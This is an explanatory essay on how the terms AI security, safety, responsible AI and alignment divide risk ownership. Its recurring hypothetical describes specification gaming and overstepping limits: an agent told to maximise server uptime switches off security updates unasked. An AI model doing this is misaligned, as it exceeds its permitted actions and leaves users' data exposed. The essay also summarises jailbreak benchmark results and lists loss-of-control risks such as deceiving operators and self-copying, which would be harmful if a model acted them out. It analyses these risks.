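# Security, safety, ethics and alignment: how the boundaries between them decide who owns AI risk

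## What security, safety, responsible AI and alignment mean, and what it is to own a risk

Organisations that build, buy or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) sort its risks under four headings: security, safety, responsible AI and alignment. Each has its own specialists and documents and, in large companies, often its own team. The headings overlap, and specialists disagree about the boundaries between them. This matters because the heading someone chooses for a risk can decide who hears about it and whether that person has the power to act.

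AI agents make the problem harder. An agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it act on other systems as well as produce text. Misaligned agent behaviour is a harmful or forbidden action that an agent takes in pursuit of a goal, when no attacker caused it and nobody asked for it. It is not obvious which of the four headings covers such behaviour, or who is accountable for it.

In a hypothetical case, a company puts an agent in charge of a server and tells it to maximise uptime, the share of time the server is running. Security updates require restarts, which take the server offline for a few minutes, so the agent switches the updates off. Nobody hacked the agent or told it to touch the updates. Uptime rises, but the server now accumulates flaws that attackers know how to exploit.

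### The four words

AI security is the protection of AI systems, and of whatever they can reach, from deliberate attack. It aims to preserve three properties taken from older information security: confidentiality (secrecy), integrity (correctness) and availability (access). *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) traces the field to adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs crafted to fool classifiers and of poisoned training data. Since large language models arrived, practitioners have also taken on guarding model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), testing whether models help people carry out cyberattacks, and containing AI agents that may themselves turn malicious. An agent's own conduct can therefore count as a security matter, even when nobody outside is attacking.

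AI safety is the prevention of serious harm from AI systems. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, trace it to debates in the mid-2000s about how to keep hypothetical machines with general intelligence beneficial to humanity. A 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", turned attention to accidents in ordinary machine learning. Some writers still confine the word to unintended failure, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call a system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". Policymakers have used the word most broadly. Coleman, Baldridge and Demanuele, in *The terminology of AI regulation*, note that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used "AI safety" for harms ranging from intellectual property infringement to nuclear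 threats.

Responsible AI is the corporate name for work on fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability, which researchers usually call AI ethics. Companies adopted the phrase in the late 2010s, when they began to publish principles for their own use of AI. Its boundary with safety varies between publications. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, but Bengio and colleagues dropped all four from the 2026 edition to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. By contrast, in the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), the networking company defines safety as systems behaving "ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently", and places accountability under security. A company that adopted those definitions would leave few risks for a responsible AI team to own.

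Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend or, in wider uses, what society values. The word comes from the same early work on superintelligent machines, which treated giving a powerful system suitable goals as a central problem. Even recent, closely related documents define it differently. In the International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, alignment is a model's propensity. Five months later, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) used the word for the activity of creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and warned that other authors' definitions are not equivalent. Yoshua Bengio chaired the first document and sat on the steering committee of the second.

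In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) count refusing to write disinformation, treating minority groups fairly, and doing what people really meant as parts of alignment. Fairness is also central to responsible AI. The last part, doing what people really meant, applies to the server. The paper gives the example of a robot that achieves an environment free of messes by disabling its own vision, so that it finds none. This is specification gaming, meeting the letter of a goal in a way that defeats its purpose (researchers call it reward hacking when it happens in training or testing). The uptime agent has done much the same by keeping the server always on without giving the company what it wanted, a server that people could rely on.

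Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that alignment with human intentions is a system requirement rather than a safety requirement. In safety engineering, a system requirement states what a system is for, and a safety requirement limits the harm it may do in the process. For example, a self-driving car has a system requirement to get into the correct lane before a turn, and a safety requirement not to cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. Khlaaf argues that developers who treat alignment as safety avoid the harder work of asking what could go wrong when the system does exactly as intended.

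On the server, "maximise uptime" is the system requirement, and nobody wrote a safety requirement such as "leave no known flaw unpatched for more than a day". An alignment researcher would object that the company never intended to leave the server unpatched, so the agent was not aligned. That objection is fair in this case, but it fails if the operator does not care about updates and the server holds other people's data. The agent would then be aligned with its operator and still unsafe, and we need Khlaaf's distinction to describe what went wrong.

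For their July 2026 agenda, Gekker and colleagues consulted more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society, in interviews or at a workshop, to rank priorities for AI security. Clearer terminology came ninth for cost-effectiveness, which weighs a problem's importance against the effort required and the attention it already gets. It did not make the top ten for importance alone. They found that "AI security" can mean protecting AI systems from cyber threats or the implications of advanced AI for national security. "Alignment" can refer to a particular user or to the values of society at large. "Trustworthiness" may cover robustness, transparency or any of several ethical concerns, and "control" may mean steering AI systems in general or one set of guardrails for artificial general intelligence.

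Gekker and colleagues use a broad meaning of cybersecurity that includes the containment of agents. Some of them disclose a commercial interest in the subject. Three work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI laboratories, and one co-founded Watertight AI, which develops tools for monitoring agents. A definition that places misbehaving agents under security suits both firms. RAND, the research institute where several of the other authors work, had the paper independently reviewed with those interests in mind. The list of double meanings also holds up when checked against the definitions above.

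### Two tests for separating safety from security

Most attempts to distinguish safety from security rely on either the cause of the harm or its direction.

Lin and colleagues distinguish safety from security by the cause of the harm. They define safety as a system's ability to avoid unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty in its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use, and security as its ability to withstand intentional attacks. A security problem therefore requires an adversary, something of value that the adversary wants, and a weakness to exploit. They illustrate the difference with a textbook example from communications. Alice sends Bob a message *m* over a noisy line. To guard against random errors, she attaches a checksum, *S* = CRC(*m*), a short number computed from the message. Bob computes the checksum of the message he receives and compares it with the one Alice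 attached. The two will rarely match if noise has corrupted the message.

An adversary, Eve, can make them match every time, because anyone can compute a checksum. She alters the message, computes the new *S* and sends both to Bob. To protect against this, Alice needs a message authentication code, *S* = MAC(*m*, *k*), which depends on a secret key *k* that only she and Bob share. Without *k*, Eve cannot produce a valid code for her altered message. Noise and Eve can do the same damage on the same line, leaving Bob with a wrong message, but a checksum protects only against noise.

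The server case involves no attacker like Eve. Lin and colleagues list misaligned objectives among the causes of safety failures, so they would classify the case as a safety failure. The analogy supports this classification, since keys and passwords would not have stopped the agent from using access it legitimately had.

Qi and colleagues distinguish safety from security by the direction of the harm. They describe safety work as preventing harm that a system might inflict on the outside world, and security work as protecting the system itself from harm and exploitation by malicious outsiders. Khlaaf drew nearly the same distinction a year earlier, but described security as guarding a system against "often-adversarial" agents or conditions in its environment. The word "often" means that a security failure doesn't have to involve an attacker.

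Qi and colleagues also explain why the two professions reason differently about evidence. Accidents follow fairly stable patterns, so safety specialists can estimate how often a failure happens and try to reduce the average loss. Attackers look for the weakest point and return to it. A failure that would happen by chance once in a million uses may happen every time for someone who knows how to trigger it, so security specialists plan for the worst case and count a defence as broken once a single attack gets through. With the unpatched server, a safety analyst would want to know how often agents of this type disable updates, while a security engineer would want to know what an attacker could do to the server now.

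### Where the tests disagree

The clearest disagreement is over where misuse belongs. Suppose a fraudster uses a chatbot to write convincing scam messages. This is a security matter because the cause is deliberate, but it is also a safety matter because the harm falls on people in the outside world and not on the chatbot. Bengio and colleagues include malicious use under safety in the International AI Safety Report and keep "security" for resilience to technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of source code. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), which reflects practice at the chipmaker NVIDIA, puts misuse under security and puts bias and false statements under safety. Lin and colleagues split misuse by intent. They class a patient's reliance on a chatbot's mistaken medical advice as a safety matter, and an attacker's use of tricks to make a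 chatbot write malicious code as a security matter.

A user's intent is also not always clear, so whether to call that user an adversary can be a matter of judgment. Qi and colleagues note that casual users sometimes give a system hostile input out of curiosity or for fun, and they cite Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that failed in 2016 because of such input.

Another disagreement concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model past its own safeguards. Critics of jailbreak research say that the results do little damage, since a jailbroken model asked how to build a bomb usually gives a naive and impractical answer. Qi and colleagues reply that the guardrail is worth defending for its own sake, so security has failed if an attacker can break it, even if the bomb recipe is useless. They add that the habit of defending guardrails will matter more as models become more capable. Both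 sides can be right, because the critics are measuring harm to the world while Qi and colleagues are concerned with the integrity of the system.

Safety and security can be measured separately. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) treat the hazard (what harmful thing the model produces) and the attack (how someone got it to) as independent, so any attack can be paired with any hazard. They tested eight models with publicly downloadable weights on 264 prompts in eleven hazard categories, from violent crime to defamation. Each model received the prompts twice, once as written and once reworked with known jailbreak techniques. On average, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The plain prompts give a safety score, and the gap measures how well the safeguards withstand an adversary.

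The scores need not move together. Three of the five larger models gave *fewer* unsafe responses under attack. Maple and colleagues are unsure why; the models may have been robust, failed to understand the reworked prompts, or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak. Eight models is a small sample, and the AI judges tended to mark safe responses as unsafe. Still, the design shows that a jailbreak can be recorded under both safety and security, so nobody has to decide which kind of problem it is.

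The uptime agent is harder to classify, because the result of the test of direction depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. If the system is the agent alone, the server is part of the outside world that the agent has harmed, so the problem is one of safety. If the system is the whole server, with the agent as one component, the agent has weakened the system's own protection. That looks like security, at least on Khlaaf's wording, and Qi and colleagues themselves count regular patching among the ordinary duties of information security. If a criminal then breaks in three months later through one of the missing patches, the test of cause also points to security, because there is now an adversary, although the decision that mattered came earlier and involved none. Lin and colleagues allow for this sequence, in which a safety flaw becomes an opening for attackers. Their definitions cover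 both the flaw and the attack, but do not settle who should have been watching in the meantime.

A definition can also lead people to overlook work. Qi and colleagues cite a US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems that explicitly excluded research on defending those systems against adversaries. They also cite medical devices, whose manufacturers already had to manage safety risks. The Food and Drug Administration still had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure manufacturers considered cybersecurity, and legislation followed in 2022. Qi and colleagues warn that academics who call for "AI safety" rules may assume the term includes security, while officials used to separating the two may write rules that leave security out. Negotiators whose languages have one word for both may also misunderstand each other.

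### Andrew Ng's case for "responsible AI"

Some people would drop the word "safety" altogether. Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, made the case in *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”* (2025) in the week of the Paris AI summit, where US Vice President J.D. Vance announced that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Ng accepts that people put AI to harmful uses, such as deepfake pornography, misinformation, addictive applications and potentially unsafe medical diagnoses, but objects to locating the danger in the technology. Ng observes that nobody talks about "laptop safety", because a laptop is neither safe nor unsafe until someone does something with it, and argues that AI is a general-purpose technology too. The term "responsible AI" puts the duty on the people who build and use applications. Ng also complains that the 2023 summit on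 AI safety at Bletchley Park wasted time on science-fiction fears and slowed European AI development without making anyone safer.

Ng partly concedes the obvious objection, that an aeroplane with a large chance of mishap even under a skilled and attentive pilot is unsafe because of how it was built. So the argument depends on whether AI is more like a laptop or an aeroplane. The laptop is a reasonable comparison for a chatbot that drafts emails, but much less so for an agent, because a laptop does not switch off its own updates when its owner asks it to stay on. The company in the example gave an ordinary instruction for a lawful purpose, and the harm came from how the agent carried it out.

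Ng could answer that an agent with permission to disable updates is itself an application, and that somebody was careless to build it that way. This seems right but incomplete. The phrase "responsible AI" is useful mainly because it prompts people to look for a responsible person, but it doesn't identify which one. The developer trained a model that games its instructions, the company's engineers gave it too much access, and a manager asked for uptime without mentioning patches.

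### What it takes to own a risk

*Risk management* (2021), a vocabulary published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines a risk owner as a "person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage risk". Accountability means having to explain the harm when it happens. For an AI system, authority means holding decision rights, a stated power to pause, stop, release or restart it.

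ISO's definition doesn't mention skill. For many business risks this omission is harmless, because an owner can hire an expert. It is more serious with AI agents, because an owner who cannot recognise specification gaming will see a server with excellent uptime and leave it alone. The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" (European Commission, *Article 26*). Full ownership therefore has three parts: being answerable, having the skill to see the problem, and having decision rights.

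Knowledge of a risk and the authority to act on it can easily belong to different people. A researcher may see exactly what an agent is doing but only be able to escalate, that is, to warn someone with the authority to act. An executive who could stop the agent within a minute may not know there is a reason to.

It can be hard to identify who is answerable for an AI agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes that every agent should have an identifiable party answerable for its actions, the business process it carries out and the guardrails around it. In a company of any size, a different person could be answerable for each. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues find that responsibility for managing the risks of agents is spread across developers, the organisations that deploy agents, cloud providers and open-source projects, none of which can ensure an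 agent's reliability alone.

Most AI developers have not clearly stated who owns their AI risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades the published risk policies of 12 companies. Only Microsoft's explicitly designates risk owners, and it scores 75% on that criterion. Nine of the 12 score 25% or less. Anthropic, which scores 50%, has a Responsible Scaling Officer, but its policy does not make clear whether that officer owns the company's AI risks or only advises on them. The grades cover only published policies, so a company's actual arrangements may be clearer.

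Someone finally notices that the server's updates are off. The table shows how someone in each of the four fields might react, though the details would vary between companies.

| Field | How it would describe the event | Whom it would call |
|---|---|---|
| Security | A server without patches, open to known exploits | The security team and, above it, the chief information security officer (CISO) |
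| Safety | An autonomous system that caused foreseeable harm because nobody set limits on it | The people who assessed the agent before its release |
| Responsible AI | A consequential decision that no human reviewed | The responsible AI office or ethics committee |
| Alignment | Specification gaming: the agent met the target and defeated its purpose | The researchers who trained the model |

The CISO probably has the most immediate power and can have the updates running again within the hour. But a security team trained to look for intruders may treat the episode as a configuration error, correct the setting and close the ticket, leaving in place an agent that still has an incentive to avoid restarts. The alignment researchers would understand the behaviour best, but they most likely work for the developer and have no say over the customer's server. The people who assessed the agent can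 change the next assessment. The responsible AI office can ask who approved the arrangement, and may or may not be able to suspend it.

None of the four would naturally start with the operations manager who wrote the instruction. Yet that manager is the most likely risk owner in ISO's sense, being accountable for the server and having the authority to turn the agent off. The manager has been reading the uptime figures every week and is pleased with them.

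## How AI safety and AI ethics researchers came to work apart

The company with the unpatched server would draw on two separate bodies of research if it consulted both its safety assessors and its responsible AI office. Safety researchers study agents that game their instructions, while ethics researchers study who should answer for the harm an automated system does. The company needs both kinds of knowledge to decide who should own the uptime agent's behaviour, but the two groups of researchers rarely write papers together and have sometimes quarrelled in public.

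### Two traditions

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned that a machine far more capable than people could cause human extinction. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned that worry into five engineering problems: avoiding harmful side effects, preventing reward hacking, supervising systems whose work people struggle to check, exploring without causing damage, and coping with conditions unlike those in training.

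Much of the AI safety field grew up outside universities. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where money and effort do the most good, made preventing human extinction a priority. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes how career advice, web forums, forecasting and prize competitions spread the field's ideas alongside research papers. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) points out that safety still has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. Safety researchers often publish new work as preprints or blog posts.

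AI ethics has more academic roots, in critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of technology. It gained momentum in the 2010s as systems already in use began to do visible harm. In the landmark 2018 paper "Gender Shades", Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial software for classifying faces by gender was less accurate for some groups than for others. The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), the field's two main conferences, began the same year.

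The two fields also have different funders. On the ethics side, the Edinburgh Futures Institute points to large responsible AI programmes funded by UK Research and Innovation, a public body. *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*, from Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, notes "a glut of funding commitments from AI companies and governments" for safety. One governance academic told Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (*Studying People to Study AI*, 2026) that "the safety groups have money and presence".

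According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers tend to trace a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to trace it to the institutions that built and deployed the system.

The disagreement became public in March 2023, when an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 critique of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and a colleague. All four objected. Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023) that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters, and that ignoring harms already happening was "a privilege that some of us don't have". The Musk Foundation was a major donor to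 the institute. The DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* attributed the harms of AI to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems".

Roytburg and Miller count broad support for the pause as common ground between the fields. This somewhat overstates the agreement, since some of the best-known ethics researchers rejected the letter calling for it.

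### The distraction argument

Ethics researchers' main complaint is that attention to speculative catastrophe displaces work on present harms, because talent, money and officials' time are limited. Someone wrongly refused a job by a biased system is worse off now, and such people disproportionately belong to already marginalised groups. If their claims have to wait until researchers have dealt with superintelligence, they may wait indefinitely, which Roytburg and Miller call "deferred justice". Critics add that technology companies gain when the public worries about future machines instead of the products they sell now.

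Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, question the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. One of its premises is that such talk increases hype and investment in AI. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made more people worry about existential risk. They also doubt that hype necessarily distracts anyone from present harms, but concede that executives who resist regulation while offering to regulate themselves could have that effect.

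The best experimental evidence concerns public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines about catastrophic risk, immediate harms or the benefits of AI, while a control group read none. The catastrophic headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. In one experiment, readers of those headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the result was just short of significance after correction for multiple tests and did not recur in the larger experiment that followed.

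This is good evidence that people can worry about both, but it doesn't show what happens to research budgets or regulators' agendas, where the distraction argument is strongest. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) still lists the effects on funding, expertise and regulatory attention as open questions.

At least one report has narrowed its scope. The International AI Safety Report dropped bias in 2026. Roytburg and Miller had already complained that landmark reports largely neglect bias and fairness, but they cited the 2025 edition, which did cover bias. Another report may cover a topic that one drops. *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety* (Häggström, 2026) argues that the two fields' supposed competition for a fixed amount of attention rests mostly on misunderstandings, and that both would do better to unite against people who want to accelerate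 AI development.

### The scoping argument

Safety researchers complain that broad social critique gives engineers too little to act on. An engineer can change a model's training data, objective, architecture or tests. A demand for "justice" or "inclusivity" may be right without specifying which of these to change. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument. It is persuasive in the server case, because no critique of corporate power would by itself stop the agent from disabling updates again.

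But ethics researchers have also produced practical tools. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list methods for detecting bias, datasheets that document training data, and model cards that document finished models. A recommendation that doesn't help an engineer can still help someone else. Naming a person who can switch the agent off doesn't change the model, but it might have protected the server sooner than better training would have.

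### Counting who writes with whom

To measure the separation, Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Most of the conferences were general meetings on machine learning or language processing; the others were FAccT, AIES and a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. They searched the papers for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". In a trial on 225 hand-labelled papers, the keyword search found 91% of safety papers and 80% of ethics papers, but also produced many false positives. They therefore used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge whether safety or ethics was each paper's main topic. Its decisions matched those of two human annotators on 91% and 94% of a sample of 120. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

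The keywords also determined the groups. Each paper's score was its number of safety keywords divided by its total keywords from both lists, so a paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scored 0.75. A score of 1 meant pure safety and 0 meant pure ethics. Only 9.5% of papers fell in between and counted as mixed. Each author's score was calculated the same way, from all their papers together.

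Roytburg and Miller then linked the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, counting a tie between any two who had written together. Their main measure is homophily, the share of ties that join people from the same group. For example, if a network has 20 ties, of which nine join two safety researchers, seven join two ethics researchers and four join one of each, homophily is (9 + 7) / 20, or 80%. It would be about 50% if the groups were the same size and people chose co-authors without regard to field. The figures for each group are lower, at 9 of 13 ties (69%) for safety and 7 of 11 (64%) for ethics, because each cross-group tie is included in both groups' totals but only once in the overall total.

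In the real network, homophily was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. These percentages are consistent with 277 ties within safety, 215 within ethics and 100 between them.

Roytburg and Miller also report that the connections between the fields depend on very few people. In the abstract, they attribute more than 85% of bridging connections to 5% of papers. But in the detailed results, the 5% are the researchers with the most co-authors, and 88.1% of the shortest chains of collaborators linking safety to ethics pass through them.

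### How far the numbers hold up

In the network, 2,328 authors (51%) had mixed profiles, which is hard to reconcile with two completely separate camps. But a single keyword from the other list is enough to make a profile mixed, and an author with several papers has several chances to use one. The lists also overlap in meaning, with "AI transparency" counted as a safety keyword and "transparency" as an ethics one.

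The mixed authors also make the 83.1% harder to interpret. The published percentages fit a count with only two groups. But under the study's definitions, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author cannot have written a paper together, because its keywords would appear in both their records and make at least one of them mixed. Every co-authorship link between the two groups must therefore include a mixed author, and Roytburg and Miller must have counted at least some mixed authors as either safety or ethics authors.

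The labels are also a problem because writing a paper together gives two people the same keywords, which pulls their scores closer. Some homophily would appear even if nobody cared which field their co-authors came from. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks whose labels they had shuffled at random, and found a statistically significant difference. But shuffling also removes the built-in resemblance between co-authors, so the comparison cannot show how much of the 83.1% comes from that resemblance. Researchers probably do prefer co-authors from their own field, but less strongly than the 83.1% suggests.

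The finding about bridges is weaker still. When the labels were shuffled, the best-connected 5% of authors still carried 86.4% of the chains, compared with 88.1% in the real data. A few prolific people hold the network together, regardless of field. The same is true within safety research. *What holds AI safety together*, a map of 200 safety papers by a group of social science PhD students, found that fewer than 10% of authors had several affiliations, but this group made up over 60% of the quarter of authors through whom the most connections ran.

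Distances in the co-authorship network give the divide some support. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were linked within five co-authorship steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. But ethics researchers were also scattered among themselves, with only 15.0% of their pairs linked within five steps.

Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints because they have not passed peer review and could lead to double counting. This is reasonable, but it leaves out a good deal of safety research. They also did not treat security as a separate group. They counted "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" (hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads) as safety keywords, and they instructed the language model to exclude papers on traditional cybersecurity threats. The study therefore cannot show how far security researchers are from the other two fields.

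### Four ways of dealing with the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at what papers contain rather than who wrote them. They compared 1,775 papers from FAccT and AIES with 1,780 safety papers, including preprints, and distinguished four forms of engagement.

| Form | What researchers do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Try to discredit the other field | 32 |
| Disengagement | Leave the other field's arguments alone | 3,373 |
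| Compartmentalised coexistence | Put both fields' concerns side by side without discussing the tensions | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Set out the disagreements and look for problems to work on together | 59 |

The language model GPT-6 Luna scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement (how directly it engaged with the other field) and integration (how far it combined the two fields' ideas). To check these scores, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves. Their agreement with the model was modest at first, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's explanations and revised some of their own scores, so the final figures are not an independent check.

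Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the papers with available text. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scoring cannot show whether a lack of engagement is deliberate. A paper on bias in mortgage lending counts as disengaged if it never mentions superintelligence, even though it has no particular reason to. Most of the disengagement probably reflects ordinary specialisation. Open hostility is rare, at 1.48% of ethics papers and 0.34% of safety papers.

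Roughly a third of the confronting and bridging papers, where the fields meet, deal with how to reason about values or teach them to a model, compared with about a tenth of the disengaged papers. None of the confronting or bridging papers deals with robustness against attack, the subject closest to security, while a fifth of the disengaged papers do.

The fields also divide the study of agents between them. Ethics researchers focus on harm that arises when people interact with agents, while safety researchers focus on harm from agents acting autonomously. On governance, ethics researchers are mainly concerned with liability and accountability, and safety researchers with technical reliability. The uptime agent acted autonomously, which makes it a subject for safety research, but ethics researchers are better prepared to work out who should answer for what it did.

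### What the researchers say themselves

In August 2026, Bo and colleagues published a survey of 93 researchers and interviews with 17 of them. They mainly studied why AI safety and ethics researchers do so little research with human participants, such as experiments and interviews. Of the 93 respondents, 32 worked mainly in technical research, 26 in sociotechnical research (studying AI together with the people who use it), 25 in governance and 10 in normative research (philosophy and ethical theory).

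Seventy-seven of the 93 respondents identified with more than one area, which fits the large share of mixed authors in Roytburg and Miller's network. But technical researchers collaborated across areas significantly less than sociotechnical or governance researchers did. When asked about four risks, ranging from the loss of programming skills to human extinction, sociotechnical researchers saw more advantage in human studies over technical methods than technical researchers did. The groups did not differ significantly in how serious they thought those risks were, so they seem to disagree more about what counts as evidence than about what is dangerous.

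Cost is part of the reason. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs under $1,000, while another had to abandon a study of people working with AI that would have cost about $300,000. Some junior researchers also said their supervisors discouraged work with human participants.

Bo and colleagues recruited mainly from people who had attended the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which was meant to bring the fields together. Their respondents are therefore likely to be friendlier to other disciplines than most, and the real gap between the fields may be wider than they found. Even so, one interviewee thought that year's attempt to bridge the fields "didn't quite work". The sample also included only seven people who worked in industry and two who worked in government.

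### From co-authors to risk owners

Co-authorship shows who has worked closely together, which is useful evidence of where expertise lies. If alignment specialists and accountability specialists rarely collaborate, a company will have trouble finding one person, or one circle of colleagues, who understands both halves of the server problem. This separation may also affect whom people think of calling when something goes wrong.

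Co-authorship is poor evidence about who owns a risk inside an organisation. Ownership requires accountability, skill and decision rights, and co-authorship bears only on skill. Two professors may publish together for years without the authority to stop a single system. In the map of 200 safety papers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each produced more papers than any other institution but collaborated comparatively little with outsiders. That pattern does not show whether a warning from one of their researchers reaches someone who can halt a release. When a company closes its ethics team, the network will not change until the team's members stop publishing. The network also omits working relationships between employees who handle incidents together every week but never publish together, and it would probably never include the operations manager or the CISO, who could have a server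 patched the same day.

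## How government AI institutes were renamed, and what left their remits

Governments choose among the same headings when they set up a body to study AI. The choice comes with a budget and a remit, which lists what the body must cover and implies what it may leave to others. Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023. By June 2025 both had dropped "safety" from the name, and the British change is more extensively documented.

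### The British remit in 2023

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) ran the British institute. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set four priorities for testing advanced models, which fared differently from one another after the institute was renamed.

| Priority in 2023 | Examples | After February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use capabilities | Help with cybercrime, weapons or disinformation | Stayed, with a new team for criminal misuse |
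| Societal impacts | Biased outputs, discrimination, privacy harms, manipulation | Bias left; research on persuasion continued |
| System safety and security | Broken safeguards, stolen model weights | Stayed |
| Loss of control | Deceiving operators, self-copying, resisting intervention | Stayed, though the first announcement omitted it |

DSIT defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, and AI security more narrowly as protecting AI systems from malicious attackers. Under those definitions, the agent that switched off a server's updates and a model that helped someone make a chemical weapon would both have been safety problems.

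DSIT stated that the institute was not a regulator and would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". The institute could supply the skill that owning a risk requires, but it had no power to make or block decisions.

### A new name and one exclusion

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the Secretary of State in charge of DSIT, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* tied the new name to "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. "Security" here means national security, whereas in 2023 DSIT had used the word to mean the protection of AI systems.

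The same press release stated that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and quoted Kyle as saying that its work "won't change". These statements are hard to reconcile because bias had been part of the institute's work, at least on paper. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* had given tools for analysing training data for bias as an example of what the institute would provide. Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, had promised that it would explore "all the risks", from social harms like bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks. According to Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, the institute had even invited grant applications on these subjects.

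Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, maintained that its focus had been on security from the start. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction*, written before the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, partly supports him because it left misinformation, bias and discrimination to other international and domestic processes. A written remit also doesn't show how many people worked on each subject. If very few staff studied bias, Kyle could have been roughly right about their daily work while still removing a duty from the institute.

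Freedom of speech is an odder exclusion, since DSIT had not listed it among the institute's priorities in the first place.

Ten days later Kyle explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science and technology committee, and in a written statement to Parliament. The statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), was slightly softer: the team's work "doesn't centre on" freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. The new name, Kyle wrote, better reflected priorities the team had always had. (An entry in the OECD's *AI Security Institute* (2026) instead attributes the new name to a broader mandate, and dates it to January.)

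Citing the 2025 International AI Safety Report, Kyle (2025) told Onwurah that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, and that the government could not ignore them. In the statement, he called the institute "critical to this mission". These passages are the nearest either document comes to discussing misaligned agent behaviour, and they keep the subject within the institute's remit. The press release had left this out, and Meyer, writing in *Fortune* at the time, concluded that the institute no longer appeared to be working on "AI running amok".

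### The objections

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, objected to the exclusion of bias. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting such risks could turn the public against AI. In UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, he accepted that addressing national security risks is an essential duty of government. But he complained that the government had earlier committed to tackling a wider range of harms through the institute, and that it was now unclear whether anyone had a plan for them.

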